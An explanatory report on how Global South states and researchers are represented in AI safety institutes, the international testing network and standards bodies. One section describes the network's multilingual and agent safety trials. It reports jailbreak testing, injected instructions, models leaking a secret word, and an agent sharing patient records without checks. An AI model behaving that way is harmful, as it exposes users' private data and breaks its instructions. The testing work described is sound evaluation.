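# Representation of Global South States and Researchers in AI Safety Institutes and Standards Bodies

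## What representation means and how to count it

Representation in AI governance means that countries and their experts take part in the bodies that test advanced AI, write technical standards for it, assess its risks and negotiate declarations about it. Most of these bodies are new. The standards organizations ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint committee on AI, in 2017. In 2023, governments began to found AI safety institutes, public offices that test the most capable AI models and study their risks, and in 2024 they linked several of them in an international network. The UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI only in February 2026.

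The states of the Global South, a loose name for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania, are affected by the rules and tests that AI safety institutes and standards bodies produce, but they hold few seats in the meetings that shape them. The exact number is hard to settle because writers disagree about which countries belong to the South, and because a seat can mean anything from observing a meeting to controlling its agenda.

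### How rules reach countries that did not write them

A safety institute produces test methods, which are sets of questions, tasks and simulated attacks that show whether a model will, for instance, help a user design a weapon. A standards committee produces a standard, a document of agreed terms or requirements that is binding only when a law, regulator or buyer requires it. A scientific panel writes an assessment of what researchers know and where they disagree. A summit ends in a declaration, which has political weight but usually no legal force.

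Standards have the clearest ways of taking effect in other countries. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim. Developing countries get some extra latitude. The duty covers goods, so it applies more clearly to the AI inside a medical scanner than to a chatbot sold as a service. Still, a ministry that sent nobody to the committee has to start from the committee's text or have a reason not to. A legislature can also turn a voluntary standard into a legal test by citing it in a statute. A government or large company that requires certification in its tenders imposes the standard on every bidder, including foreign ones.

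Test methods affect other countries through the products tested. If a developer fixes a model after an institute's tests and then sells it worldwide, users everywhere get a system that evaluators tested in the languages they thought of and for the dangers they thought of. Assessments and declarations spread less directly, as ministries with few AI specialists borrow their findings and vocabulary.

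Rules also often spread by imitation. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, gives two precedents from other fields: the European Union's data protection law, which many countries took as a model, and a minimum corporate tax that began in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, and the G20 before more than 130 countries joined. Something similar has begun in AI. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a Chilean bill that sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no risk, close to the tiers of the EU's AI Act. They also list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay as countries outside the OECD that adhere to its AI principles. By contrast, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some language with the EU law but groups risks quite differently, with separate headings for environmental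 harm and for threats to African values.

### Three definitions of the Global South

Use of the term "Global South" has grown much faster than agreement on what it means. *The 'Global South' in the study of world politics* (Haug et al., 2021) reports a search of the Scopus database that found one publication with the term in its title, abstract or keywords in 1994, 30 in 2005 and more than 1,600 in 2020. A cursory look suggested that most of them did not define it. *The Rebirth of the Global South* (Bull and Banik, 2025) distinguishes at least five readings, some of which do not refer to countries at all. One, for example, defines the South as wherever people resist domination. The equator does not work as a dividing line either, because India and China lie north of it. Counting seats in a committee therefore requires a cruder definition, and three tests are in common use.

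One test of whether a state belongs to the Global South is membership of the **Group of 77**, a coalition of developing countries that bargains jointly inside the UN. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now gives its membership as 134. The Group publishes a list of members, but membership is not fully settled. The list includes China, but the Chinese government does not regard itself as a member, which is why the coalition speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, lists 135 parties under that name in its negotiations.

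Many writers define the Global South by income, counting every economy outside the World Bank's high-income group. Each July the Bank sorts economies by national income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. For the year to June 2026, the high-income group began above $13,935 per person. China was in the upper-middle group, Kenya in the lower-middle, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the high. The next update moved six economies up and none down, and left these four in the same groups (World Bank, *Who moves up and why*).

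China emphatically describes itself as part of the Global South. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in March 2026 that "China's root is in the Global South" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). Levin's *China Will Always Be a Developing Country* dates Wang's first use of the term to 2023. In 2025, China gave up one practical benefit of developing-country status, the special treatment it had sought at the World Trade Organization (RSIS, 2026).

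Singapore describes itself differently to different audiences. At the Group of 77's summit in Kampala, one of its ministers pledged support to "fellow developing countries" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, January 2024). In August 2024, the prime minister told Singaporeans they lived in a "developed economy". *After 59 Years, who are you Indeed*, a Cambridge University Press blog post by Huang Fan, a doctoral student in international law, compares several such statements. At the World Trade Organization, where members choose their own status, Singapore calls itself a developing country and forgoes the special treatment that goes with it. The United Arab Emirates aligns itself with the Group of 77 and, in the UAE Mission to the UN's *Statement of the United Arab Emirates*, claims a place among the "leading Global South providers of development assistance". An Emirati minister has also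 described the country as a bridge between South and North (Khaleej Times, 2025). Kenya is the easiest to classify, because it was one of the 77 self-declared developing countries that founded the Group.

| Country | Group of 77 | World Bank income group, to June 2027 | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | On the Group's list, though Beijing denies membership | Upper-middle: South | Global South |
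| Singapore | Member | High: not South | Developing abroad, developed at home |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | High: not South | Global South donor, also a bridge to the North |
| Kenya | Founding member | Lower-middle: South | Developing country |

Suppose a committee has ten seats, held by these four countries and six from Western Europe. The South has 40 percent of the seats by the Group's list and 20 percent by income. It has 30 or 40 percent by self-description, depending on whether the Singaporean asked considers Singapore part of the South.

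The World Bank classifies 129 economies as below high income in its lists to June 2026. That total is close to the Group of 77's 134 members, but the two sets differ. An income-based definition includes Türkiye, Ukraine and Serbia, which do not belong to the Group, but excludes members such as Saudi Arabia, Chile and Uruguay, which chairs the Group in 2026.

Definitions also vary in published work on AI governance. Adan lists Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica as the OECD members usually placed in the Global South. Okolo and Raji, who prefer the term "Global Majority" and define it by socioeconomic marginalization and race, list Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Some writers combine criteria. The Policy Center for the New South, for example, requires membership of the Group, self-identification as a developing economy, and a shared history of marginalization.

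Haug and colleagues recommend defining the Global South separately for each issue, which seems right for AI, where China is hard to classify. Bull and Banik describe an ongoing dispute over whether China, the world's second-largest economy, belongs in the category, and point out that its interests often diverge from those of smaller states. China is also one of the two leading powers in AI. Including it adds only one seat to the South's total but changes what the total measures, so it is worth having figures both with and without China.

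### Descriptive and substantive representation

Even a perfect count of seats measures only part of representation. The standard account, political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, distinguishes four meanings of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. Formalistic representation concerns how someone obtained the position and who can punish them for misusing it. Symbolic representation depends on whether the represented accept a person as standing for them. Descriptive representation is resemblance to the represented in looks, interests or experience. Substantive representation is action on behalf of the represented, judged by whether the policies the representative advances serve their interests.

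The descriptive and substantive views matter most for AI bodies, and a body can satisfy either one without the other. A committee with members from every African country could publish a test suite that covers no African language, doing well on resemblance but badly on results. A committee of Europeans could include those languages and do the reverse. Pitkin never fully explained how the four views fit together, and her scheme doesn't guarantee that more of one kind of representation brings more of another.

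They also require different evidence. Membership lists and members' nationalities are enough to measure descriptive representation, which is probably why most published figures measure it. Measuring substantive representation requires knowing which proposals a delegation made, which of them survived into the final text, and whether the text would have read the same without them. The last is often impossible to establish. It also matters whose idea of a country's interest one uses, since a health ministry and a national AI start-up may well want different things from the same standard. According to the encyclopedia, some theorists go by what the represented say they want, and others by an objective standard of what is good for them.

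### A ladder of participation

Representation can be measured by what participants are allowed to do. This measure falls between counting who is listed and identifying who influenced the final text. Most participation takes one of seven forms, ranging from weak to strong.

1. **Being invited.** The host picks the guests and can leave them out next time.
2. **Observing.** The participant receives the papers and follows the work.
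3. **Speaking.** The participant can take the floor or send comments, which the others are free to ignore.
4. **Voting.** The participant helps decide whether a text passes. Where a body works by consensus, the equivalent is the power to object.
5. **Drafting.** The participant writes the wording that everyone else then has to amend. This ranks above voting because most sentences in a long technical text never come to a separate vote.
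6. **Chairing.** The participant runs the meeting, hands out the drafting work and judges when the room has agreed.
7. **Setting the agenda.** The participant decides which questions the body takes up at all, before anyone drafts or votes.

This order is rough, because a chair that rotates every few months may count for less than a good drafter who stays for years, and a country may lack the staff to use a formal right. States also do not climb the rungs in sequence. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025, so they had no obligations under it. Conversely, a state's adherence to finished principles shows that it agrees with them, but not that it helped write them. Okolo and Raji make a similar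 distinction between countries that attend on the sidelines or sign after the drafting is over and countries that help originate a text.

### A state's seat and a researcher's seat

All of this applies most easily to states. A government, or the national standards body that stands in for it at ISO, chooses, instructs and can replace its delegate, and the seat stays with the country. Researchers on scientific panels, including the UN's, serve as individuals. Their governments may have nominated them but are not supposed to tell them what to conclude.

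Political theory has long distinguished delegates, who follow the expressed wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes Edmund Burke, the classic defender of trustees, who insisted that Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". A negotiation between governments is such a congress. A scientific panel is meant to be closer to Burke's ideal, and if a member took orders from a foreign ministry, colleagues would consider it a fault in the panel rather than a success for that ministry's country.

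Some seats mix state and individual representation. National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft ISO and IEC standards, but in the working groups the experts act in a personal capacity, and companies often pay their salaries. An expert nominated by Kenya's standards body could work for an American firm.

People in a region cannot vote a researcher off a panel, so what the researcher does for them depends on choosing the right person at the start. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this the selection model of representation, which relies on finding someone who already wants what the represented want rather than on monitoring and punishing an agent. On that model, the list of nominators deserves as much attention as the list of members.

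Researchers are also hard to count by country because many of them move. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers go abroad, most often to the United States. The figure is a few years old and covers only the elite of the field, but they are the most likely candidates for an expert panel. Raji, a lawyer licensed in Nigeria, is studying for a doctorate at the University of Illinois, and would be counted in the North by workplace but in the South by professional origin. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. Citizenship, or the country where someone trained, gives some idea of the experience they bring. The workplace shows whose laboratory, computers and funding support them, and which country keeps the knowledge and contacts when their term on the panel ends.

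## The international network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government offices that test advanced AI models in nine countries and the European Union. The offices compare test methods and run joint trials, and since 2026 they have also published guidance for other evaluators. Kenya is the only member that belongs to the Global South under every definition in common use. The members' reports on their joint trials are detailed enough to list who translated each language, so readers can compare Kenya's contribution as a member with those of Global South countries outside the network.

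### Founding and membership

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, India was among the 27 countries that joined the EU in a general ministerial statement on AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press. A smaller group, consisting of the EU and ten countries, signed up for the Network and agreed to invest in safety institutes and make their work compatible (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). India was not in this group.

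Six months later, on November 21, 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's first topics as fake or AI-generated content, the testing of large models, and risk assessment.

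Membership mostly followed from having signed in Seoul. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) compared the list of members with the list of Seoul signatories just before the launch. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU, and Kenya was the one addition. The paper found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or how the members would make decisions, and described the Network as more a gathering than an organization. The American hosts called the ten members "initial", suggesting that more would follow.

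The US Agency for International Development promised $3.8 million for AI safety work in partner countries outside the network. According to SIIA, an American software trade association, this was the largest annual contribution at the launch. The US government dismantled the agency the following year.

The Network has ten members, of which two (Kenya and Singapore) are Southern by the Group of 77's list and one (Kenya) is Southern by income. China is not a member, so whether it counts as Southern does not affect these totals. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts Kenya and Singapore, though it gives the Network eleven members and the official lists give ten. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, counts only Kenya. Neither count includes a country from Latin America, South Asia or the Arab world.

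The definition of the Global South makes an unusually large difference here because Singapore leads much of the Network's technical work and runs many of the tests. If the definition excludes Singapore, the South has one ordinary member and no part in the leadership.

The network's membership has not grown since its founding. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten members, and there is no sign of an eleventh by December 2026. India is the obvious candidate. It now has its own safety institute, and the Network announced in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it would meet at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. There appears to be no public record of India applying to join or of the members inviting it.

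### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This removed the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a new focus on the science of measuring what AI can do, and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The role includes leading work to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

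The United States stayed in the network and openly stated its reasons. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute, which is part of NIST, the US standards agency, wants technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims make Chinese membership hard to imagine. The network's narrower focus on measurement probably also leaves less room for members who want to discuss issues such as jobs or the environment.

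In February 2026, the Network published its first written output under its new name, a list of eight points of agreement. Most concern good scientific practice, such as setting a clear objective and reporting uncertainty. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently from place to place.

In July the members completed their first full guidance document for outside evaluators, meant to complement an American one. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes it under four headings, none of them on language: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and running and logging the tests.

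Three institutes also published papers on questions the members had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when time, computing power and expertise are short. Kenya's institute didn't write any of these papers, although the topic of France's paper would have suited it well.

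### The multilingual trial

The members had run joint trials in November 2024 and February 2025, before the name change. Languages of the Global South first had a large part in the second trial. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, all except the United States, tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore led the work.

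The institutes tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The tests were in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions).

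The organizers took nearly all of this material from existing test sets. They drew 400 prompts from MLCommons, a US-based industry consortium, 251 jailbreaks from a set by Meta, and 48 privacy prompts from a set by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Teams translated these 699 prompts into more than 6,000 new ones, though some translated only part of the set. Most teams began with machine translation, and native speakers corrected the results.

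Singapore's institute gave the prompts to both models. A third model graded each answer on whether it was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human graders at the participating institutes reviewed the same answers in their languages. If a human and the grading model disagreed, the human's grade was final.

Averaged across languages, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, by at most roughly 10 to 15 percent. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the gap was not confined to languages with little training data. On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, trailing the best performer by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

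Vij and colleagues call the overall lag slight, which seems fair for the typical prompt but not for jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. The Kiswahili results also depended heavily on the model, with the two models as much as 31 percentage points apart in some categories.

Kenya's graders described what went wrong in more detail. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Others gave part of a harmful procedure before noting that it was illegal, although the same model had refused outright in English. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway. The grading model also made mistakes. One answer opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the grading model recorded no refusal.

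The institutes treated the scores as indicative and were more interested in the method. They reported a single run per language, and most languages had very few graders. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. The problems with translation and automatic grading are more likely to remain.

### Kenya and the trial of AI agents

Kenya did more in the third trial, which tested AI agents (models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out). The same nine members took part. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU ran the cybersecurity tests, and Kenya and four other members analyzed the transcripts.

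Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, about one in eight of the fraud tasks used, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They covered fraud such as phishing and impersonation, and the institute also wrote the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. Most of the 156 tasks that each agent received in each language again came from public test sets.

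Some of Kenya's tasks mention the phone company Safaricom and its mobile money service, M-Pesa. These tasks went into the common set, so teams working in French or Japanese also had to translate and grade them. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognize.

An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or handled an ambiguous but innocent request safely. In Kiswahili, the stronger agent passed 50.6 percent of its tasks and the weaker one 19.9 percent, compared with about 57 and 24 percent in English. The weaker agent failed all 29 tasks in which a malicious user asked for sensitive information. The stronger one shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

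Automatic grading also worked badly in Kiswahili. The two grading models' verdicts differed from those of Kenya's human graders on roughly 38 and 42 percent of the tasks, compared with averages of about 23 and 28 percent across all languages. An institute without Kiswahili speakers that relied on a grading model would therefore have got many verdicts wrong.

The scores are too uncertain to rank languages by safety. Seah and colleagues warn that a 2 percent difference amounts to about three tasks, and that some tasks failed because of faulty translation or broken tools. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks unfinished because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The same could well happen in Kiswahili, where technical failures were also common.

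### What Kenya's seat added

A country did not need to be a member of the Network for its language to be tested. Members supplied graders for several languages spoken mainly in other countries, as the table shows for the Global South languages in the two trials.

| Language | Trial | Institute that supplied graders | Main countries of its speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | Both | Kenya | Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda |
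| Malay | Multilingual | Singapore | Malaysia, Brunei, Singapore |
| Hindi | Agents | Singapore | India |
| Telugu | Both | Canada | India |
| Farsi | Both | Canada | Iran |
| Cantonese | Multilingual | Canada | China |
| Mandarin | Both | Australia | China |

India, Iran and China are not members, yet their languages make up most of the list. The organizers wanted some languages with a lot of training data and some with little, and they could use those with native speakers at the institutes. As a result, both trials included Telugu but left out Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which together have far more speakers.

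Canada's team acknowledged the limits of testing a language from abroad. It translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law, with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. As a result, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. For Telugu, a single native speaker graded the answers in the first of the two trials.

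The translated prompts also reflected the concerns of the countries where they were written. One of the Japanese privacy prompts is a question about whether a named high-school student is Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. In the Telugu version, one model garbled the student's name and mistook it for part of a school's name. Test writers in India would more likely have asked about caste.

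Kenya was in much the same position in the multilingual trial. Its staff could report how models handled the prompts in Kiswahili, but the prompts and the kinds of harm tested came from American and Japanese test sets. Kenya therefore contributed expertise and local judgment but had little say over which dangers to test. Canada might have found its own Kiswahili speakers, as it did for Telugu and Farsi.

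The ten fraud tasks are better evidence that Kenya's seat mattered. A team in Ottawa or Singapore would have been much less likely to think of fraud involving M-Pesa, and once the tasks were in the set, every other team had to deal with them. This counts as drafting on the ladder of participation. However, Kenya did not lead a strand of either trial, and its tasks added a Kenyan version of a risk that the other members had already chosen to test.

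Kenya's influence on the Network's guidance is harder to establish. The February 2026 point about languages and cultures fits the Kenyan findings, but Singapore, Japan, Korea and Canada had reported similar problems and also had reason to ask for it.

### The case for a small club

Adan, Guest and Araujo favor wider membership but give reasons for caution. New members might have less expertise in AI safety or weaker cybersecurity. Some tests show how far a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and governments are reluctant to share such results even with friendly states. Methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities could help a rival build a stronger one. AI companies that voluntarily let an institute test their models might stop if they expected the results to reach many other governments.

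Staffing is also a problem. Each language in the trials needed translators and native-speaking graders, and the agent trial also needed people who could tell an unsafe agent from a broken tool. Singapore's institute ended up running most of the language tests for all the participants. Adan and colleagues add that it could be wasteful for every country to set up an institute just to qualify for membership.

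Secrecy is a weak reason to keep countries out of the work the Network has published so far. The trials relied mainly on public test sets, and the organizers published the multilingual prompts online. Adan and colleagues themselves suggest keeping the most sensitive methods among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, a smaller group than the present ten members. Britain and the United States could keep secrets between themselves whether or not India joined. The staffing argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to countries with very few AI specialists. It hardly applies to India, whose graders would have been useful for Hindi and Telugu.

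Thigo replies that the exclusion of Southern countries is structural. He spoke in New Delhi in February 2026 at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a separate group of research organizations. Digital Watch's summary of the event, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), quotes him calling the new group "timely but also late" and pointing out that Kenya is the only Southern country among the institutes. He also argued that governance is fundamentally about power and that safety should include environmental harm, bias, misinformation, and accountability throughout a system's life.

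Thigo considered most rich countries outsiders too. "The global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies," he argued. If he is right, a seat in the Network gives even France or Australia only limited influence over the most advanced models, and would give another Southern state less.

Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research organization Digital Futures Lab, said at the same event that many Southern countries are unlikely to have a safety institute any time soon, so a network of institutes will exclude them even if nobody objects to them. Abhishek Singh of India's national AI program was more concerned with access to tools. He noted that Britain's institute and others were already working on ways to test models, and asked how the rest of the world could use them. Publishing the prompts and grading guides, as the Network did for the multilingual trial, provides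 some of that access without adding members.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that extra seats would help much while the institutes' task stays the same. They argue that the institutes study the dangers of the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use, such as software that scores families for child-welfare services. Over a decade, they found fewer than twenty published audits or assessments of such systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

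Galdon Clavell and Magaard somewhat overstate their criticism when they describe the institutes as concerned only with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference, since the joint trials covered the everyday problems of fraud and privacy. Their point about systems already in use still stands, because the trials ran models on prepared prompts and tasks, and nobody examined a working system in a Kenyan bank or hospital.

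Adan and colleagues propose a three-tier compromise. Core members, those with well-resourced institutes, would have full votes and access to everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would join working groups and see some of the shared material but not vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating seats for other core members.

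This would let more countries in quickly, but most Southern states would enter without a vote, and under a strict reading of the criteria, even Kenya might not qualify for the top tier. Adan and colleagues also suggest, more briefly, that regional institutes could each represent many countries. The EU already does this for Germany and Italy, which signed in Seoul and have no seats of their own. Africa, Latin America and South Asia have no regional seat in the Network.

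## Safety institutes and research networks founded in the Global South

Most Southern governments have no seat in the Network, and some have begun to set up their own safety bodies. India has a national institute, and Southeast Asian governments have plans for a regional network. In Africa, mostly researchers have led the effort, proposing an institute for the whole continent and opening a smaller research hub. Research and civil society organizations from several regions have also formed a network that does not depend on governments. Some of these bodies are not yet operating.

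| Body | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| India's AI Safety Institute | National government | Operating, under the national AI program |
| Institute in Brazil | National government | No confirmed institute |
| Institute in Kenya | National government | Kenya takes part in the Network's trials, but a separate institute is unconfirmed |
| ASEAN safety network | Southeast Asian governments | Announced |
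| African AI Safety Institute | Researchers | Proposed |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | A university and a research center in South Africa | Funded and operating |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Fifteen organizations | Operating |

### India's institute

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on January 30, 2025. According to Sengupta (2026) in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, its mandate is to promote research that reflects India's social, cultural and linguistic diversity and uses Indian data.

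India's AI safety institute has a hub-and-spoke structure. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the hub grows out of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI program. The spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that join the hub and take on projects under the Safe and Trusted AI part of the Mission. The institute therefore looks more like a research funder than like Britain's institute, which tests models with its own staff.

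Tech Observer reports that the government approved ₹10,371.92 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) for the whole Mission over five years. Most of the Mission's work has little to do with safety, and the institute's share does not appear to be public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the institutes in the Network at $10 million. If that is a yearly figure, an Indian institute with the same budget would need about 4 percent of the Mission's money over five years.

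The clearest output so far is a set of funded projects. The Mission received more than 400 submissions to its second call for proposals on safe and trusted AI and chose five, according to The Mainstream's *IndiaAI Selects Five Projects to Advance Safe and Trusted AI*. The Mission's funded projects include Saakshya, a tool for detecting deepfakes. It is unclear how much credit the institute deserves for this work, since the call opened on December 10, 2024, seven weeks before the government announced the institute's creation.

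By March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, was describing the institute as working on tools and frameworks with universities, start-ups and public bodies. The institute appears not to have published any test reports like those from the Network's joint trials. It is operating, but mainly to coordinate other people's research.

### Brazil and Kenya

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a comparative study by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, includes Brazil and Kenya. The study maps "existing and upcoming" institutes, so a country's inclusion does not mean that its institute is already operating. Sengupta's selective table of institutes, which draws on the study, includes India but not Brazil or Kenya.

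Brazil could probably afford an institute. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that less than 0.5% of that goes to oversight and governance. That share is at most about $21 million, which could fund an institute with the average budget in the Network for two years but would leave nothing for other oversight.

Kenya was a founding member of the Network, and Kenyan graders worked on the multilingual trial. Yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) reported that no African state had a dedicated safety institute or office. The Kenyan graders may belong to an existing ministry or agency. Australia also joined the Network as a founding member, a year before its government announced an institute, so membership is poor evidence that a country has an institute.

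### The African agenda

The 25 authors of the African agenda work mostly at African universities and research organizations. Segun and Adams are at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. They borrow the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment written for the AI summits, and list ten risks for the continent:

- **Malicious use:** threats to democracy and human rights, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, military misuse, cybercrime and financial fraud, and abuse of women and girls.
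- **Malfunction:** unreliable systems, and bias.
- **Systemic risks:** lost jobs, and environmental damage.

Some of the entries rest on fairly specific evidence. OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana have also used deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. The entry on jobs cites the call centers and other outsourced office work that several English-speaking African countries have tried to attract for a decade, and which chatbots can now partly replace.

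Other entries are weaker. One concerns rumors that led people to attack health workers during the Ebola outbreak in Congo, but those rumors spread before generative AI was in wide use. The entry on foreign influence covers Huawei's and Microsoft's investments in African data centers, which may create dependence but are not malicious use in any ordinary sense. The list is more convincing as a guide to where African societies are vulnerable than as a measure of how much harm AI has already done.

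The paper reports that 11 of the 41 African countries measured, or 26.8 percent, showed concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center itself produces. Researchers for the index counted a country if they found evidence of at least one of three things: government frameworks, government actions, or work by non-state actors. Only Kenya had evidence of all three.

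This was a low bar, since a country could pass on the work of a charity or university even if its government did nothing. The share of governments doing something may therefore be smaller than 26.8 percent. Plans also counted, and part of Kenya's evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy. However, the researchers may have missed activity that left no public trace, and they left more than a dozen African states unassessed.

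The 26.8 percent figure is also old, and is best read as a baseline from before most governments on the continent had addressed the subject. The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy and before South Africa published a draft policy with a section on safety. The Global Center scheduled a second edition of the index for July 2026, with evidence it began collecting in September 2025.

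Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Governments base AI policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to economic and social harm.
2. Africa founds its own AI Safety Institute.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. Researchers build an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with test sets in at least 25 African languages.
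5. The African Union holds a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The forum has the strongest political backing, because the African Union's strategy already calls for an annual conference. Segun and colleagues propose that the forum also publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

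The institute, which is still only a proposal, would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Segun and colleagues do not specify a host country, budget or legal form, and they say little about whether companies would have to cooperate.

A smaller version, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, is already running. The Global Center on AI Governance leads it with the University of Cape Town, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who helped write the agenda, head the Hub. It offers training and does research, and one of its main projects is a register of the harms that AI does to women and girls, compiled with community organizations.

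Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund the Hub through a multi-year grant. Both countries belong to the Network, and neither is obliged to renew the grant. Such support can end quickly. USAID promised money for safety work outside the Network only months before the US government began to dismantle the agency. The Hub also lacks a government mandate, so it has no formal standing to ask a company or ministry for access to a system.

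### ASEAN's planned network

The governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have announced plans for a regional AI safety network, which Malaysia promoted as ASEAN chair in 2025. Their joint work on AI has so far been more limited. The ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics, which Sengupta summarizes, gives companies seven principles for ordinary commercial AI and encourages national governments to keep their rules compatible, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

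A Southeast Asian network would have one advantage over an African institute, because Singapore already has a working institute and ran most of the language tests in the Network's trials. Its neighbors could borrow its methods and staff, and some of their languages might get tested without their joining the Network. But Singapore would probably set the agenda, much as it does in the trials.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

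Five organizations that study AI in use founded the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched on February 20, 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. The founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

The group now has fifteen members, including Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organization, Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, and the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an American technology company. Membership is therefore a loose guide to who speaks for the South. A company's presence also matters more in a group that promises independent evidence about companies' products.

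At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab set out five projects for the coming year, which Digital Watch recorded:

- Test sets for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya.
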